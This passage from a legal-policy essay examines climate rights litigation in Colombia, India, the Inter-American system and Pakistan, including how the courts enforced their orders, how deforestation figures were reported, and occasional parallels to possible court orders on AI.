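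| The same three bodies | Draw up an "intergenerational pact for the life of the Colombian Amazon", with measures to bring deforestation and greenhouse gas emissions to zero | 5 months |
| Every municipality in the Colombian Amazon | Update and carry out its land-use plan, including measurable steps to reach zero deforestation | 5 months |
| The three regional environmental authorities | Write a plan to fight deforestation through police, judicial or administrative measures | 5 months |

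The court set a shorter deadline for the action plan than the six months the plaintiffs had requested, but it rejected or left out several of their other requests. It did not order a moratorium on the main activities that drive deforestation until the plan was ready, a criminal investigation by the national prosecutor, or a review of whether the parks service had enough money for policing. Its orders also omitted the 2020 deadline for zero deforestation, although the plaintiffs had asked for a plan to meet it and the judges had cited the state's broken promise to show that it was at fault.

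The judges described that promise as an obligation under the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement sets no target for Colombia's forests. The government made the promise in a declaration with Germany, Norway and Britain during the Paris conference, in which those countries offered money for results. A political statement to foreign donors therefore helped to prove a violation of constitutional rights. This is encouraging for a petitioner whose government has signed only a declaration at an AI summit, although a court that looked more closely at the source might give such a declaration less weight.

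Governments can also change their commitments. In December 2020, when Colombia's promise of zero net deforestation fell due, a new national policy moved the target to 2030. Because the court's orders set no date for reaching zero, the new target did not plainly contradict them.

### Supervision by the tribunal that had said no

Under the rules on tutelas, the court that first heard a claim checks whether officials obey the final order, even if that court had ruled the other way. The Bogotá tribunal chamber that had rejected the claim in February therefore had to supervise compliance with the Supreme Court's order. The Supreme Court gave it no timetable for hearings or progress reports. By contrast, the Constitutional Court spent years supervising compliance with T-025, its own ruling on displaced families.

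All the deadlines had expired by about September 2018, a month after Iván Duque succeeded Juan Manuel Santos as president. The municipalities did not yet have instructions from the environment ministry (Minambiente). Environmental authorities set rules that local land-use plans must respect, and the ministry did not publish its guidelines for updating those rules under the ruling, *Lineamientos para la actualización de las determinantes ambientales*, until 2019.

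In April 2019, a year after the judgment, the plaintiffs reported to the tribunal that the government was not complying. By then President Duque's draft development plan had proposed only to stop annual deforestation from growing, which would have allowed losses to continue at the very high level of 2017. After criticism, the government adopted a target of a 30 per cent cut. The plaintiffs reported again in 2020 and were still dissatisfied.

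The Tribunal Superior de Bogotá called officials to hearings, some of them in the Amazon's regional capitals. In an order that seems to date from late 2019, it told the departments of Vaupés, Amazonas and Guainía to make sure that representatives attended from their *corregimientos*, which are areas that belong to no municipality. These areas cover much of the most remote forest, but the Supreme Court had addressed its order on land-use plans only to municipalities. The tribunal also noted that the ruling bound the defence ministry, and took account of a national council against deforestation that Congress had created that year.

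In June 2024 the tribunal was still holding a hearing on compliance with orders that should have been carried out within five months. A judge can fine a person who disobeys a tutela or order their arrest for up to six months, but there is no sign that the tribunal has punished anyone over the Amazon orders. Deciding whom to punish would have been difficult because dozens of mayors, governors and ministers shared the work, and many had left office before the tribunal could establish what they had failed to do.

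The case that Rodríguez-Garavito's own organisation won was only a partial success by the standard he had drawn from earlier rulings. The Supreme Court stated the right strongly and let officials choose the means, but it left the monitoring to a reluctant tribunal. In Lahore, Shah had let the government's own plan define the duties, but he held a hearing almost every month and could at least show that officials were attending and reporting.

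### Counting the hectares

The obvious test of the ruling is how much forest Colombia lost afterwards, but people often misreport the figures. Ideam, the state's institute for weather and environmental research, publishes annual figures and quarterly early-warning estimates. The annual figures count natural forest that people have converted to something else. Ideam defines natural forest as an area of at least one hectare, mainly of trees, with a canopy at least five metres high that covers at least 30 per cent of the ground, and it excludes plantations. The quarterly estimates come out faster so that officials know where to look.

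The table contains only annual figures, in hectares rounded to the nearest thousand. The Amazon totals for 2015 and 2016 come from the judgment, and the 2023 total comes from Análisis Urbano, a Colombian news site. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Reuters' *Colombia’s 2025 forest loss hits two-decade low, government says* (2026). The others come from Ideam's yearly announcements.

| Year | Colombian Amazon | All of Colombia |
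|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 57,000 | 124,000 |
| 2016 | 70,000 | 179,000 |
| 2017 | 144,000 | 220,000 |
| 2018 | 138,000 | 197,000 |
| 2019 | 98,000 | 159,000 |
| 2020 | 109,000 | 172,000 |
| 2021 | 113,000 | 174,000 |
| 2022 | 71,000 | 124,000 |
| 2023 | 44,000 | 79,000 |
| 2024 | 77,000 | 114,000 |
| 2025 | 78,000 | 119,000 |

Colombia had promised zero net deforestation in the Amazon by 2020, but that year the region lost over 50 per cent more forest than in 2016, the year whose losses had prompted the lawsuit. The loss was clearly smaller than in 2016 only in 2023. These figures are gross, but regrowth could not plausibly have offset the 109,000 hectares lost in 2020.

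The national and Amazon totals are easy to confuse. The plaintiffs' 2024 filing appears to mix them, much as the Supreme Court had done in 2018. Comparing the Amazon's forest loss in 2016 with the whole country's in 2018 would suggest that deforestation had almost tripled, when the Amazon's had roughly doubled.

The reported trend also depends on the starting year. When the government announced the 2025 figures, a Reuters headline called them a two-decade low, while El Espectador's *La deforestación en Colombia creció frente a 2024* (2026) reported that deforestation had grown by 5.2 per cent from 2024. The government was comparing 2025 with 2021, when the loss was much larger, and describing the whole period from 2022 to 2025 as the lowest in two decades. Mongabay's *Colombia poised for another drop in deforestation in 2025, data show* (2026) described the 2024 result as a 34 per cent fall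 from the previous year, but that fall was from 2021. Deforestation in 2024 was more than 40 per cent higher than in 2023.

Early deforestation warnings are useful if kept separate from the annual series. For 2024 they put the Amazon's loss at 68,330 hectares, while the annual count was 77,124. For 2025 they showed a 6 per cent increase, according to La Silla Vacía's *Deforestation in the Amazon Increased 6% in 2025*, while the annual figures show an increase of under 1 per cent. Partial-year figures can also mislead. Mongabay's optimistic headline in January 2026 was based on the first nine months of 2025, but the early warnings later showed that about half of that year's loss in the Amazon came in the last three months.

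The only estimate for 2026 covers January to March. Ideam's *Análisis de los núcleos Detecciones Tempranas de Deforestación* (2026) estimates that the Amazon lost 37,660 hectares of forest in those months, 10,608 more than in the same months of 2025, an increase of nearly 40 per cent. Multiplying this figure by four would not give a sound estimate for the year, because people clear most forest in the dry season. The estimated loss fell from 21,064 hectares in February to 2,415 in March.

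### Guerrillas, presidents and coca

The figures are not enough to attribute either the fall in deforestation after 2017 or the forest loss since then to the ruling, because too much else changed at the same time.

The biggest change came before the lawsuit, when the FARC, the guerrilla army that controlled much of the Colombian Amazon, signed a peace agreement in 2016 and disarmed in 2017. The FARC had restricted clearing there, partly because the canopy hid its fighters from the air. After it disarmed, land grabbers, ranchers and other armed groups moved in faster than the state did, and deforestation doubled in a year. The judges knew this and told the authorities to fill the gap the FARC had left. Some of the later decline in deforestation may have happened because the rush for land ended.

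FARC fighters who rejected the peace agreement later controlled many of the same areas. Around 2022, their commanders began forbidding farmers to clear forest and fining those who disobeyed, while Gustavo Petro's new government was preparing to negotiate with them. In 2023, deforestation fell to its lowest level in the series. In early 2024, as talks with the largest dissident group were breaking down, the environment minister, Susana Muhamad, accused the group of letting clearing resume to pressure the government. If she was right, the group had more control over deforestation than the Bogotá tribunal did.

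The three presidents also had different policies. Duque relied heavily on the army. Mongabay reported that officials under Petro credited a containment plan that included more cooperation with Indigenous communities and zoning in rural areas. Others told the site that Petro's government had stopped destroying coca by force, so farmers no longer had to move and clear new land. Cattle prices and dry weather also affect deforestation. There is no similar forest with the same armed groups and presidents but no court order, so researchers can't isolate the effect of the judgment.

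A better test is whether the ruling made officials do things they would not otherwise have done. The ministry wrote its land-use planning guidelines because of it, and the hearings made mayors and governors explain themselves. These effects are real but much smaller than the judges wanted.

### Soldiers in the parks

The order for urgent action within 48 hours had the worst side effects. In April 2019 Duque launched Operation Artemisa, which sent soldiers, police and prosecutors into national parks and forest reserves to act against people clearing land. Dejusticia, which won the case, says the government used the order to justify the operation against peasants. Families in the region accused soldiers of burning their houses and seizing their cattle.

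The judges' language made a military operation easier to defend, though they had not ordered one. In Dejusticia's English translation of the Supreme Court of Colombia's *STC4360-2018* (2018), they write of "merciless predators, irrational colonizers" in the territory that armed groups had taken. They told the regional authorities to use police measures and wanted the state to have an active presence in the forest. They did not distinguish between an investor who pays to clear 500 hectares and a family with no other land. A patrol can find the family much more easily, since the investor may live in a distant city.

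No peasant organisation was a defendant, so nobody had to ask the settlers how a sudden crackdown would affect them. Bhuwania made the same complaint about the slum demolitions in Delhi. Some of the settler families had lived in the forest for decades, and the peace agreement had promised land to poor farmers and help for those who gave up growing coca. The Supreme Court could have ordered the government to speed up those programmes along with the policing. They cost more and take longer than a raid, so a president under a 48-hour deadline was unlikely to choose them without a court order.

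An order about AI could go wrong in a similar way. If a court in Bogotá gave ministers two days to act against the misuse of advanced models, the ministers could not reach developers abroad, but they could quickly block services or monitor the Colombians who use them. Before setting the deadline, the judges would need to state whom the order targeted and hear from the people it might hurt.

Indigenous peoples say that nobody consulted them, although their reserves cover a large part of the Colombian Amazon and the state has a legal duty to consult them before taking measures that directly affect them. Six Indigenous associations supported the plaintiffs in court, but they could not give consent for the dozens of other peoples in the region. The judges did not mention the duty to consult in their orders. They required the government to let "affected communities" take part in the action plan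 and the pact, which is a weaker guarantee than formal consultation. A new land-use plan can restrict where people may farm, hunt or build, and some of these peoples were managing the forest long before a ministry existed to order its protection.

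## Climate rights declared in India and the Inter-American system, 2019 to 2025

Colombia's Supreme Court relied on established rights, such as life and health, when it ordered ministers to write a plan for the Amazon. By contrast, India's Supreme Court announced a new constitutional right in March 2024, to be free from the adverse effects of climate change, but ordered no new action on emissions, floods or heat. The case concerned a bird, and the court's judgment also lifted most of the protection it had given that bird three years earlier.

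### The bustard and the power lines

The great Indian bustard is about a metre tall and among the heaviest birds that can fly. It once lived across much of India, but most survivors are now in and around the Thar Desert in the west. The International Union for Conservation of Nature has estimated that there are between 50 and 249 mature birds. A bustard's eyes are on the sides of its head, which helps it notice predators on open ground but not a thin cable straight ahead. Females usually lay a single egg, so the species recovers slowly when adults die flying into power lines.

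In 2019 M. K. Ranjitsinh and other conservationists petitioned India's Supreme Court. Ranjitsinh had helped draft the country's 1972 wildlife protection law, according to *M.K. Ranjitsinh and Others v. Union of India and Others*, a case note in the American Journal of International Law. The petitioners asked the Court to stop officials from approving energy projects in and around the most important habitats, to have the power lines, wind turbines and solar panels already there removed, and to appoint a committee to supervise the work, as in *Godavarman*. In their later judgments, the judges did not discuss what personal stake the petitioners had.

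On 19 April 2021 the court ordered power companies to bury all low-voltage lines in the bustard's habitat. High-voltage lines are harder to bury, so the judges appointed three people to decide where burying them was feasible, and gave the companies a year to do the work in those places. In the meantime, the companies had to fit overhead lines with bird diverters, markers that make cables easier to see. The order covered about 99,000 square kilometres in Rajasthan and Gujarat.

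Much of India's best land for solar and wind power is in the same region. In November 2021 the ministries of environment, power and renewable energy asked the court to loosen the order. They said that the order covered far more land than the birds used, that burying high-voltage lines was technically impossible, and that India would burn more coal and struggle to meet its Paris Agreement commitments. They also objected that the court had not heard the renewable energy ministry before ruling. Bhuwania had made the same criticism of public interest litigation in which courts ruled without hearing slum dwellers, who had no ministry to request a second hearing for them.

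### A right drawn from two articles

India has no single law on climate change. Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud acknowledged this in *M K Ranjitsinh v. Union of India* (Chandrachud, 2024), the judgment he wrote for a bench of three on 21 March 2024, but he did not think the gap left people without a right.

Chandrachud began with constitutional provisions that tell the state and citizens to protect nature but that courts cannot enforce. Article 21, which protects the right to life, is enforceable, and the court had long read a right to a clean environment into it. He reasoned that drought, flooding, crop failure and the spread of disease damage people's health, and that the right to life includes a right to health.

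He then added Article 14, which guarantees equality. If climate change makes food scarce, poor communities will suffer more than rich ones. Rising seas threaten a resident of the Lakshadweep islands far more than someone in landlocked Madhya Pradesh, and Indigenous communities may lose their culture along with their land. Drawing also on the state's own commitments and the scientific consensus, he concluded that people have "a right to be free from the adverse effects of climate change". He thought this right was inseparable from the right to a clean environment, but that the growing damage made it necessary to state it separately.

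He wrote that governments must take effective measures against climate change and make sure everyone has the capacity to adapt to it. He set no target or deadline for either duty and did not find that the government had breached them.

The judges then withdrew the 2021 restrictions and gave the question to a new committee of seven, mostly wildlife and forestry specialists, with two advisers from the electricity sector. They listed thirteen reasons why burying all the lines was not feasible, including that underground cables cost four to five times as much and lose more power. The judges also wrote that India was using only 3 per cent of the area's solar and wind potential, and that leaving the rest untapped would require another 93,000 megawatts of coal power.

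Some of these reasons are weak. The judges wrote that underground transmission cables come only in 400 kilovolts, but wrote in the next item on their list that 220-kilovolt cables already ran underground in some places. The coal figure assumes that the 2021 order would have stopped all further development, but the three-member committee had been approving overhead lines where companies could not bury them.

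### Did the court need the right?

Indian courts must follow the reasoning that the Supreme Court needed to reach its decision. The Court's other remarks, called *obiter dicta*, are influential but do not bind later courts in the same way. Navroz Dubash and Shibani Ghosh acknowledge in *Towards Operationalising a New Climate Right for India* (The India Forum, 2024) that the new climate right arguably rests on such remarks.

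They are probably correct, because none of the thirteen reasons mentions the right. The judges could have changed the order just because it was impractical. The best evidence that the right had some effect is a later paragraph, which the American Journal's case note calls perhaps the most significant in the judgment. There Chandrachud wrote that judges must bear in mind India's treaty commitments and the new right when a petitioner asks for something that would interfere with them. The right therefore counted against the petitioners, though the result would almost certainly have been the same without it.

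The duty is also hard to apply. Dubash and Ghosh argue that it is too broad for a petitioner to prove a breach easily, and that the judges did not explain who can claim the right or against whom. The operator of a coal power station could argue that the right protects the station because its electricity helps people survive hotter summers, while opponents could cite the same right to demand its closure.

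Dubash and Ghosh also criticise the emphasis on solar power. India produces about 6 per cent of the world's annual emissions, so adaptation would protect Indians more than cutting the country's emissions would. Shah had reasoned the same way about Pakistan in *Leghari*. Chandrachud mentioned adaptation but said little about what it would require.

Another open question is whether the right binds companies. Chandrachud did not say, but *Pioneering Decision from the Indian Supreme Court* (2024), a guest post on Columbia Law School's climate law blog, argues that it may, because Indian courts have enforced other environmental rights against private parties.

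### Whose side the right served

Critics noted that the government was the first to benefit from the right. Birsha Ohdedar of SOAS University of London makes this case most fully in *India's New 'Climate Right'*, arguing that the court used the right mainly to justify power lines for large energy projects. He adds that officials often classify the land for such projects as "wasteland" although herders and small farmers depend on it, and that most of the electricity goes to cities and industry. In 2019 the Rajasthan High Court dismissed a petition against a solar park and called renewable energy "the mantra of the day". Ohdedar worries that judges can now cite a constitutional right to reject similar challenges.

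The bustard's supporters objected that the bird lost protection it already had. Down To Earth's *Was there a judicial balancing* welcomes the new right and calls the judgment "constitutionally ambitious but practically evasive".

Many defenders of the right accept most of this. In *India's New Constitutional Climate Right* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Parul Kumar and Abhayraj Naik wrote that the judges had trusted the government's technical claims too readily and ignored the harm that big solar parks can do. They also noted that power lines from coal plants would benefit from the change. But they called the judgment historic because later petitioners could use it. Indian lawyers had often presented climate arguments as ordinary pollution claims, which judges were more likely to accept. After *Ranjitsinh*, they could make those arguments openly and cite the Supreme Court.

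The defenders are right that a government's victory in one case does not stop its opponents from using the same right in the next. But the danger the critics describe is real, and it is not limited to climate change. A government could cite a right to be safe from dangerous AI to defend its own AI programme or to justify monitoring people who use foreign models.

### The committee's report

The bustard's case continued, and its ending was better for the petitioners than the 2024 judgment had suggested. The committee reported on Rajasthan in September 2024 but could not agree about Gujarat, so the court told it to try again. On 19 December 2025 two judges accepted the recommendations for both states. The Supreme Court of India's *M.K. Ranjitsinh v. Union of India* (2025) sets out what they ordered:

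- Strict protection covers 14,013 square kilometres in Rajasthan and 740 in Gujarat, together about 15 per cent of the area in the 2021 order.
- In those zones, companies may not build new wind turbines, expand existing solar parks or open new ones of more than two megawatts.
- New overhead lines above 11 kilovolts must run through special corridors.
- Companies must bury or reroute the most dangerous existing lines within two years, including 250 kilometres in Rajasthan that India's Wildlife Institute had identified.

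The committee recommended no restriction on new lines outside the zones, so the birds lost protection in most of the territory that the 2021 order had covered. But inside the zones, the ban on new turbines and large solar parks went further than that order, which dealt only with power lines. Officials also had to bury hundreds of kilometres of cable, which makes the sweeping technical objections raised in 2024 look overstated.

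Solar developers argued that the committee's restrictions conflicted with India's renewable energy commitments. One industry association said that 21 projects, totalling over 9,000 megawatts, were waiting for permission. The government's lawyer defended the committee, and the judges rejected the developers' main objections. They also refused the petitioners' request to add 657 square kilometres that connect two bustard habitats, even though one committee member had supported the addition. They deferred to the majority of the experts on almost every point. Ohdedar had feared that energy companies would benefit from the climate right, but in this round the judges did not mention it, and it helped neither the companies nor anyone else.

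The judges did make another broad declaration, writing that a company, like a citizen, has a constitutional duty to protect the environment, and that power generators near the bustard should behave like guests in its home. None of their sixteen directions enforces this duty. They made a senior wildlife official responsible for the work on the power lines and closed the case without setting a date for him to report to the court.

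### Looking for a court that has used the right

In 2017 Ridhima Pandey, a nine-year-old girl from the Himalayan state of Uttarakhand, asked the National Green Tribunal, India's specialist environmental court, to make officials consider climate change when they assess new projects and to require a national carbon budget. The tribunal dismissed her claim in 2019 in a two-page order, finding no reason to presume that the government was ignoring the Paris agreement, and she appealed.

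The Supreme Court has been much more active on appeal. It appointed two lawyers to assist it in December 2024, and in February 2025 it brought eight ministries into the case because they appeared "to be working in silos", according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Ridhima Pandey v. Union of India*. Later that year it asked the power ministry for a plan to cut emissions from electricity.

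*Climate Change Obligations of the State*, a page on Supreme Court Observer, an Indian site that follows the court, treats these orders as building on *Ranjitsinh*. But *The Great Indian Bustard and climate rights* (Mishra and Siddiqui, 2026) noted in October 2026 that the orders do not expressly invoke the new right and that the case was still pending. The judges almost certainly knew of the right. The Supreme Court of India's record of the February hearing, *Ridhima Pandey v. Union of India* (2025), lists Justices P. S. Narasimha and Manoj Misra. Misra had signed the 2024 bustard judgment, and Narasimha later headed the bench that decided the bustard case in 2025.

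The Rajasthan High Court, which had taken up the danger of heatwaves in 2024, issued a more practical order on 17 April 2025. Justice Anoop Kumar Dhand criticised officials for failing to carry out the state's Heat Action Plan. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Beat the Heatwave and Climatic Change*, he told them again to provide cooling spaces, shade, drinking water and warnings for outdoor workers, relying mainly on the right to life. A right against the effects of climate change should cover protection from extreme heat, but Dhand could reach his decision with that older right and the published plan. No Indian court appears to have ordered a government to do anything based on the *Ranjitsinh* right alone.

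### The Inter-American Court's climate opinion

Chandrachud drew support from a 2017 opinion on the environment by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The court, based in Costa Rica, can rule against Latin American and Caribbean states that accept its authority, and it answers legal questions from governments in the region. In January 2023, Chile and Colombia asked it what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. At the time, Colombian officials were still answering to the Bogotá tribunal over the Amazon.

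The Inter-American Court of Human Rights published Advisory Opinion OC-32/25 on the climate emergency on 3 July 2025, after receiving written observations from more than 600 governments, organisations and individuals (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025). CEJIL's *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency* (2025) explains that the judges divided the subject into basic rights, such as life and health, procedural rights, and the rights of vulnerable groups.

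The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a right to a healthy climate, deriving it from the right to a healthy environment. Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers, notes that the judges distinguished damage to the climate system from pollution and the loss of species. India's bustard dispute shows why the distinction is useful, since a solar park can help the climate and harm wildlife. The right protects each person as well as the shared interest of present and future generations in a stable climate. The judges thought it unfair for people alive now to leave their descendants a disproportionate share of the burden.

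The standard of care matters most for other kinds of danger. States normally owe due diligence, which means making a serious effort to prevent harm without guaranteeing success. A government must inspect a chemical plant, for example, but an accident does not by itself prove that the government failed in its duty. Because climate change is so grave, the Inter-American judges required heightened due diligence. States must assess the risks thoroughly, use the best available science, take ambitious measures to avoid the worst outcomes, and keep checking whether those measures work. They must also supervise companies and cooperate with other countries. According to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #3/2025* (2025), this means in practice a target and strategy for cutting emissions, rules for corporations, and a national adaptation plan that the state keeps up to date.

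This is much more specific than *Ranjitsinh*. A claimant can check whether a government has a target, a plan and a record of monitoring, and point to whatever is missing.

The judges went further on irreversible damage. By four votes to three, they declared that the ban on human conduct that could irreversibly upset the balance of the ecosystem that supports life is a peremptory norm of international law, a rule that no treaty can set aside, like the bans on genocide and slavery. Such a norm is supposed to be accepted by the world's states as a whole, so a narrow majority of one regional court is thin support for it. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, did not go that far in its own climate opinion three weeks later.

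The judges told states to move towards letting groups and members of the public sue over the climate, to decide such cases within a reasonable time, and not to demand evidence that claimants cannot realistically obtain. This supports the Colombian Supreme Court's decision to let 25 young people sue over a danger to everyone. A claimant would still have to persuade a national judge to apply the opinion.

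### What national judges can do with the opinion

OC-32/25 is an advisory opinion with no losing party, so nobody can go back to the Inter-American Court to complain that a government has ignored it. The court does supervise its judgments against particular states, keeping the cases open and making the states report on their progress. In 2023, for example, it found Peru responsible for the poisoning of people in La Oroya, a smelting town in the Andes, and ordered a clean-up and medical care.

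Climate claimants will therefore have to use the opinion in their own courts. *Opinión Consultiva 32*, by AIDA, an environmental law organisation that works across the Americas, describes the opinion as having "legal weight and authoritative interpretive value" for every member of the Organization of American States. The Inter-American Court expects judges in countries that have joined the American Convention on Human Rights to take its opinions into account when they interpret national law. Colombia's constitution also requires judges to interpret constitutional rights in line with the human rights treaties the country has ratified, so a tutela judge in Bogotá would have good reason to follow the opinion.

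Other courts may be less willing to follow the Inter-American Court. In 2017 Argentina's Supreme Court refused to annul one of its own judgments, even though a binding ruling of the Inter-American Court had ordered Argentina to do so. The United States and Canada have never ratified the Convention. The Inter-American judges say their opinion applies to those countries too, through their membership of the Organization of American States, but a US judge is very unlikely to order anything on that basis. A similar opinion about AI would therefore have the least effect in the United States, where most frontier developers are.

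### Declaring a right and supervising a plan

In *Leghari*, Shah announced no new right, but he made officials account for tasks that ministers had already adopted.

Chandrachud also could have checked whether officials were carrying out the government's climate plans, but he did not. He cited India's national missions on solar power, energy efficiency and forests, and its promise to invest more in adaptation, to show that the government took climate change seriously. He praised the ambition of India's target of 175 gigawatts of renewable power by 2022 without saying that the country had missed it by about 50 gigawatts. Colombia's Supreme Court, by contrast, had treated its government's failure to keep a promise as evidence against the government.

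The judges in the bustard litigation used both methods. They declared the climate right once and did not return to it, but they supervised the protection of the bird for more than four years, through two committees, status reports and repeated hearings. That supervision produced a map, a list of cables and a deadline in December 2027. It is uncertain whether the companies will meet the deadline, since the judges no longer supervise the case.

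A declaration can still become useful much later. Shah relied on *Shehla Zia* in *Leghari* 21 years after it was decided, so two years without an order do not prove that India's climate right will never be useful. But Shah also had a detailed plan with dates. A petitioner relying on the *Ranjitsinh* right will probably do best to combine it with a similar document, such as the heat plan that Dhand told Rajasthan's officials to follow.

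## Pakistan and Mexico restrict their courts, 2024 to 2026

A judge hearing Asghar Leghari's climate petition in Lahore today would have less freedom than Syed Mansoor Ali Shah had in 2015. Pakistan's parliament amended the constitution in October 2024 to stop judges from acting without a petition. A second amendment, in November 2025, moved fundamental rights cases from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court. Shah, by then on the Supreme Court, resigned in protest.

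### What the 2024 amendment changed

For decades, Pakistan's Supreme Court could open a case without a petitioner (*suo motu*) if it saw a question of public importance about fundamental rights. Judges used this power on matters ranging from pollution to the price of sugar. The 26th Amendment abolished it (EU Agency for Asylum, *Major judicial and constitutional reforms*).

The same amendment added Article 199(1A) to *The Constitution of Pakistan*. The article forbids a High Court to make orders "on its own or in the nature of suo motu exercise of jurisdiction" if they go "beyond the contents of any application". On this wording, a judge hearing a petition about smog could not use the petition to reorganise the province's schools.

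The clause opens with "For removal of doubt", which suggests that parliament thought it was restating the law, and it largely was. Shah himself had held, in a Supreme Court case about motorcyclists riding without helmets, that High Courts cannot act on their own motion and need an application from an aggrieved party, according to Dawn's *Supreme Court warns against unbridled judicial overreach*.

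Parliament also gave environmental petitioners an explicit right in Article 9A, which reads, "Every person shall be entitled to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment." Judges had derived that right from the right to life, as Akhtar did in *Shehla Zia*. The Supreme Court soon relied on Article 9A in a case about disappearing forests. Courting The Law's *Supreme Court on Forest Depletion and Article 9A* calls the case the article's first concrete application. The article does little for a petitioner worried about AI, who would still have to argue from the right to life.

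### The Federal Constitutional Court

Pakistan's 27th Amendment passed parliament in less than a week and became law on 13 November 2025. The *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) deletes Article 184, the source of the Supreme Court's power over fundamental rights, and puts a similar power in a new Article 175E. Petitioners can still go to a High Court instead, under slightly different rules.

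| | High Court (Article 199) | Federal Constitutional Court (Article 175E) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | "any aggrieved person" | "a person" |
| Threshold | No other adequate legal remedy | A question of public importance about a fundamental right |
| What the judges may order | Appropriate directions to any person or authority, including a government | Orders of the same kind |
| Limit on acting unasked | No own-motion orders beyond the contents of the application | No case unless somebody has applied |

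The new court's generous rule on standing does not require a petitioner to be "aggrieved", which leaves room for someone who sues over a danger to everyone. Even *Shehla Zia* might qualify, since it began with a letter from four residents, and a letter is arguably an application. But the court cannot start a case on its own initiative, for example in response to a newspaper report.

It can, however, take a case away from another court. Article 175E(5) lets it call for the record of any pending case that raises a substantial question about the meaning of the constitution, "on its own motion or otherwise", and make whatever order it thinks fit. It also decides whether to hear appeals from the High Courts' rulings under Article 199. It could therefore take a case like *Leghari* from a judge in Lahore while the case was still being heard.

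The new court's decisions bind every other court, while the Supreme Court's decisions bind every court except the new one. *Shehla Zia*, a Supreme Court decision, is therefore now only persuasive in the new court, which is the court most likely to make the final decision on a petition about an uncertain technology.

### The case for the amendments and the case against

The government said the 27th Amendment would give constitutional questions to specialists and free the Supreme Court to hear ordinary appeals. According to *Shifting the Scales* (Malik, 2025), supporters cited the Supreme Court's backlog of 56,169 cases, while critics replied that about 2.3 million cases were waiting in the lower courts, which the amendment does nothing to relieve. Germany, Italy and Turkey have separate constitutional courts. The two largest parties in Pakistan's government had promised one in 2006, when both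 were in opposition.

The better argument for the amendment is that the Supreme Court had overreached, which a government could fairly want to stop. In *27th Amendment from CPE lens*, Haq and Shakoori (2025) are critical of the amendment but accept that judges had exceeded their constitutional limits, "from removing elected prime ministers to fixing administrative prices."

In *Pakistan* (2025), the International Commission of Jurists, which campaigns for the rule of law, objected mainly to who chooses the judges. The president appointed the new court's first chief justice on the prime minister's advice, and its first judges on the same advice after consultation with that chief justice. A commission chooses later judges, and only five of its thirteen members have to be judges. The International Commission of Jurists found no criteria for these choices beyond the basic qualifications for the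 job. It also objected to the lifelong immunity from prosecution that the amendment gives the president and the highest military officers.

One of its complaints, about the transfer of judges, matters a great deal for long-running cases. The president may now move a High Court judge to another province without the judge's consent, on the commission's recommendation, and a judge who refuses faces disciplinary proceedings. In 2015 Shah protested when the government tried to transfer Sajjad Ahmad, the official who knew the climate plan best. The judge hearing such a case could now be transferred too.

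In his resignation letter, quoted in Huda's *Two Supreme Court justices resign in protest of 27th Constitutional Amendment*, Shah called a constitutional court above the Supreme Court "entirely alien to the common-law world". This is an overstatement, since South Africa, whose legal system is partly common law, has had a Constitutional Court since the 1990s. How the court's judges are appointed is a much stronger reason for concern than the court's existence.

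Both arguments are hard to test in court because the amendment also rewrote Article 239 so that no court may question a constitutional amendment "on any ground whatsoever."

### The new court's first rulings

In April 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the Sindh provincial government in *Province of Sindh versus Javed Iqbal Barqi and others*. The province had issued a notice that let general administrators run its environmental protection agency and did not mention the technical qualifications in the older rules. The judges held that the qualifications still applied. They reasoned that an unqualified head might fail to control pollution, which would infringe the rights in Articles 9 and 9A. A petitioner could adapt that argument to any technical regulator, including one for AI.

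The Federal Constitutional Court's other rulings gave less support to judicial supervision. In 2018 and 2019, the Supreme Court had used an appeal over one illegal building in Karachi to order action against illegal buildings across the city. Tanoli and Iqbal (2026), in *FCC recalls orders that led to Nasla Tower demolition in Karachi*, report that those orders led to the demolition of a fifteen-storey apartment block. In *Abdul Karim versus Nasir Salim Baig and others* (2026), the new court recalled the orders. It said that the case had drifted into "continuous mandamus" and that a court may go beyond the parties' claims only where necessary to resolve the dispute before it. It also objected that a building agency's reports alone were no basis for demolishing people's homes, which is close to Bhuwania's criticism of the Delhi slum cases.

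In June the court set aside a Sindh High Court judge's directions on how police should handle arrests. The judge had taken them from a 1996 ruling of India's Supreme Court, although Sindh had since adopted its own rules. *Amjad Ahmed Sheikh versus Government of Sindh & others* (2026) calls this judicial overreach and an exercise of own-motion jurisdiction, which a High Court does not have. Judge-made rules like India's *Vishaka* guidelines would now be very vulnerable on appeal in Pakistan.

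The July ruling on the Margalla Hills, a national park beside Islamabad, is harder to judge. The Islamabad High Court had decided public interest petitions about the park, pending since 2011, together with a private dispute over the Monal restaurant's lease. In 2024 the Supreme Court declared every restaurant lease in the park invalid. The new court reversed that in *Metropolitan Corporation, Islamabad v. Monal Group of Co* (2026), because the facts were still in dispute in a civil court and other people affected had never had a hearing. The second reason is a good one, but the judges also put the Capital Development Authority, which had leased Monal its site in 2006, in charge of administering the park. A separate wildlife board still has to check that new buildings comply with a 2024 conservation law.

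*Courts can't bypass law in pursuit of justice* (Malik, 2026) reports that, in an August ruling on compensation for land, the court held that the constitutional power to do "complete justice" does not let judges create substantive rights or override statutes. This reasoning applies beyond land cases and leaves little room for a court to invent duties for AI developers where parliament has passed no law.

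*Writ petitions maintainable against any person or body* (2026), a report by the state news agency APP, describes a ruling that helps claimants by holding that High Courts may direct any person, institution or regulatory body to respect fundamental rights. A petition could in principle name a technology company's local office as well as a ministry.

### Could a High Court still run another *Leghari*?

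A Pakistani High Court can probably still supervise officials as Shah did in Leghari's case, if the petition asks for it. Article 199 still lets the court give whatever directions are appropriate to enforce a fundamental right, and neither amendment forbids a judge to hold monthly hearings or appoint a commission. The new limit is that orders must stay within the subject of the petition. Leghari complained that officials were ignoring the entire climate Framework, so most of what Shah did about water, forests and disaster planning would have been allowed.

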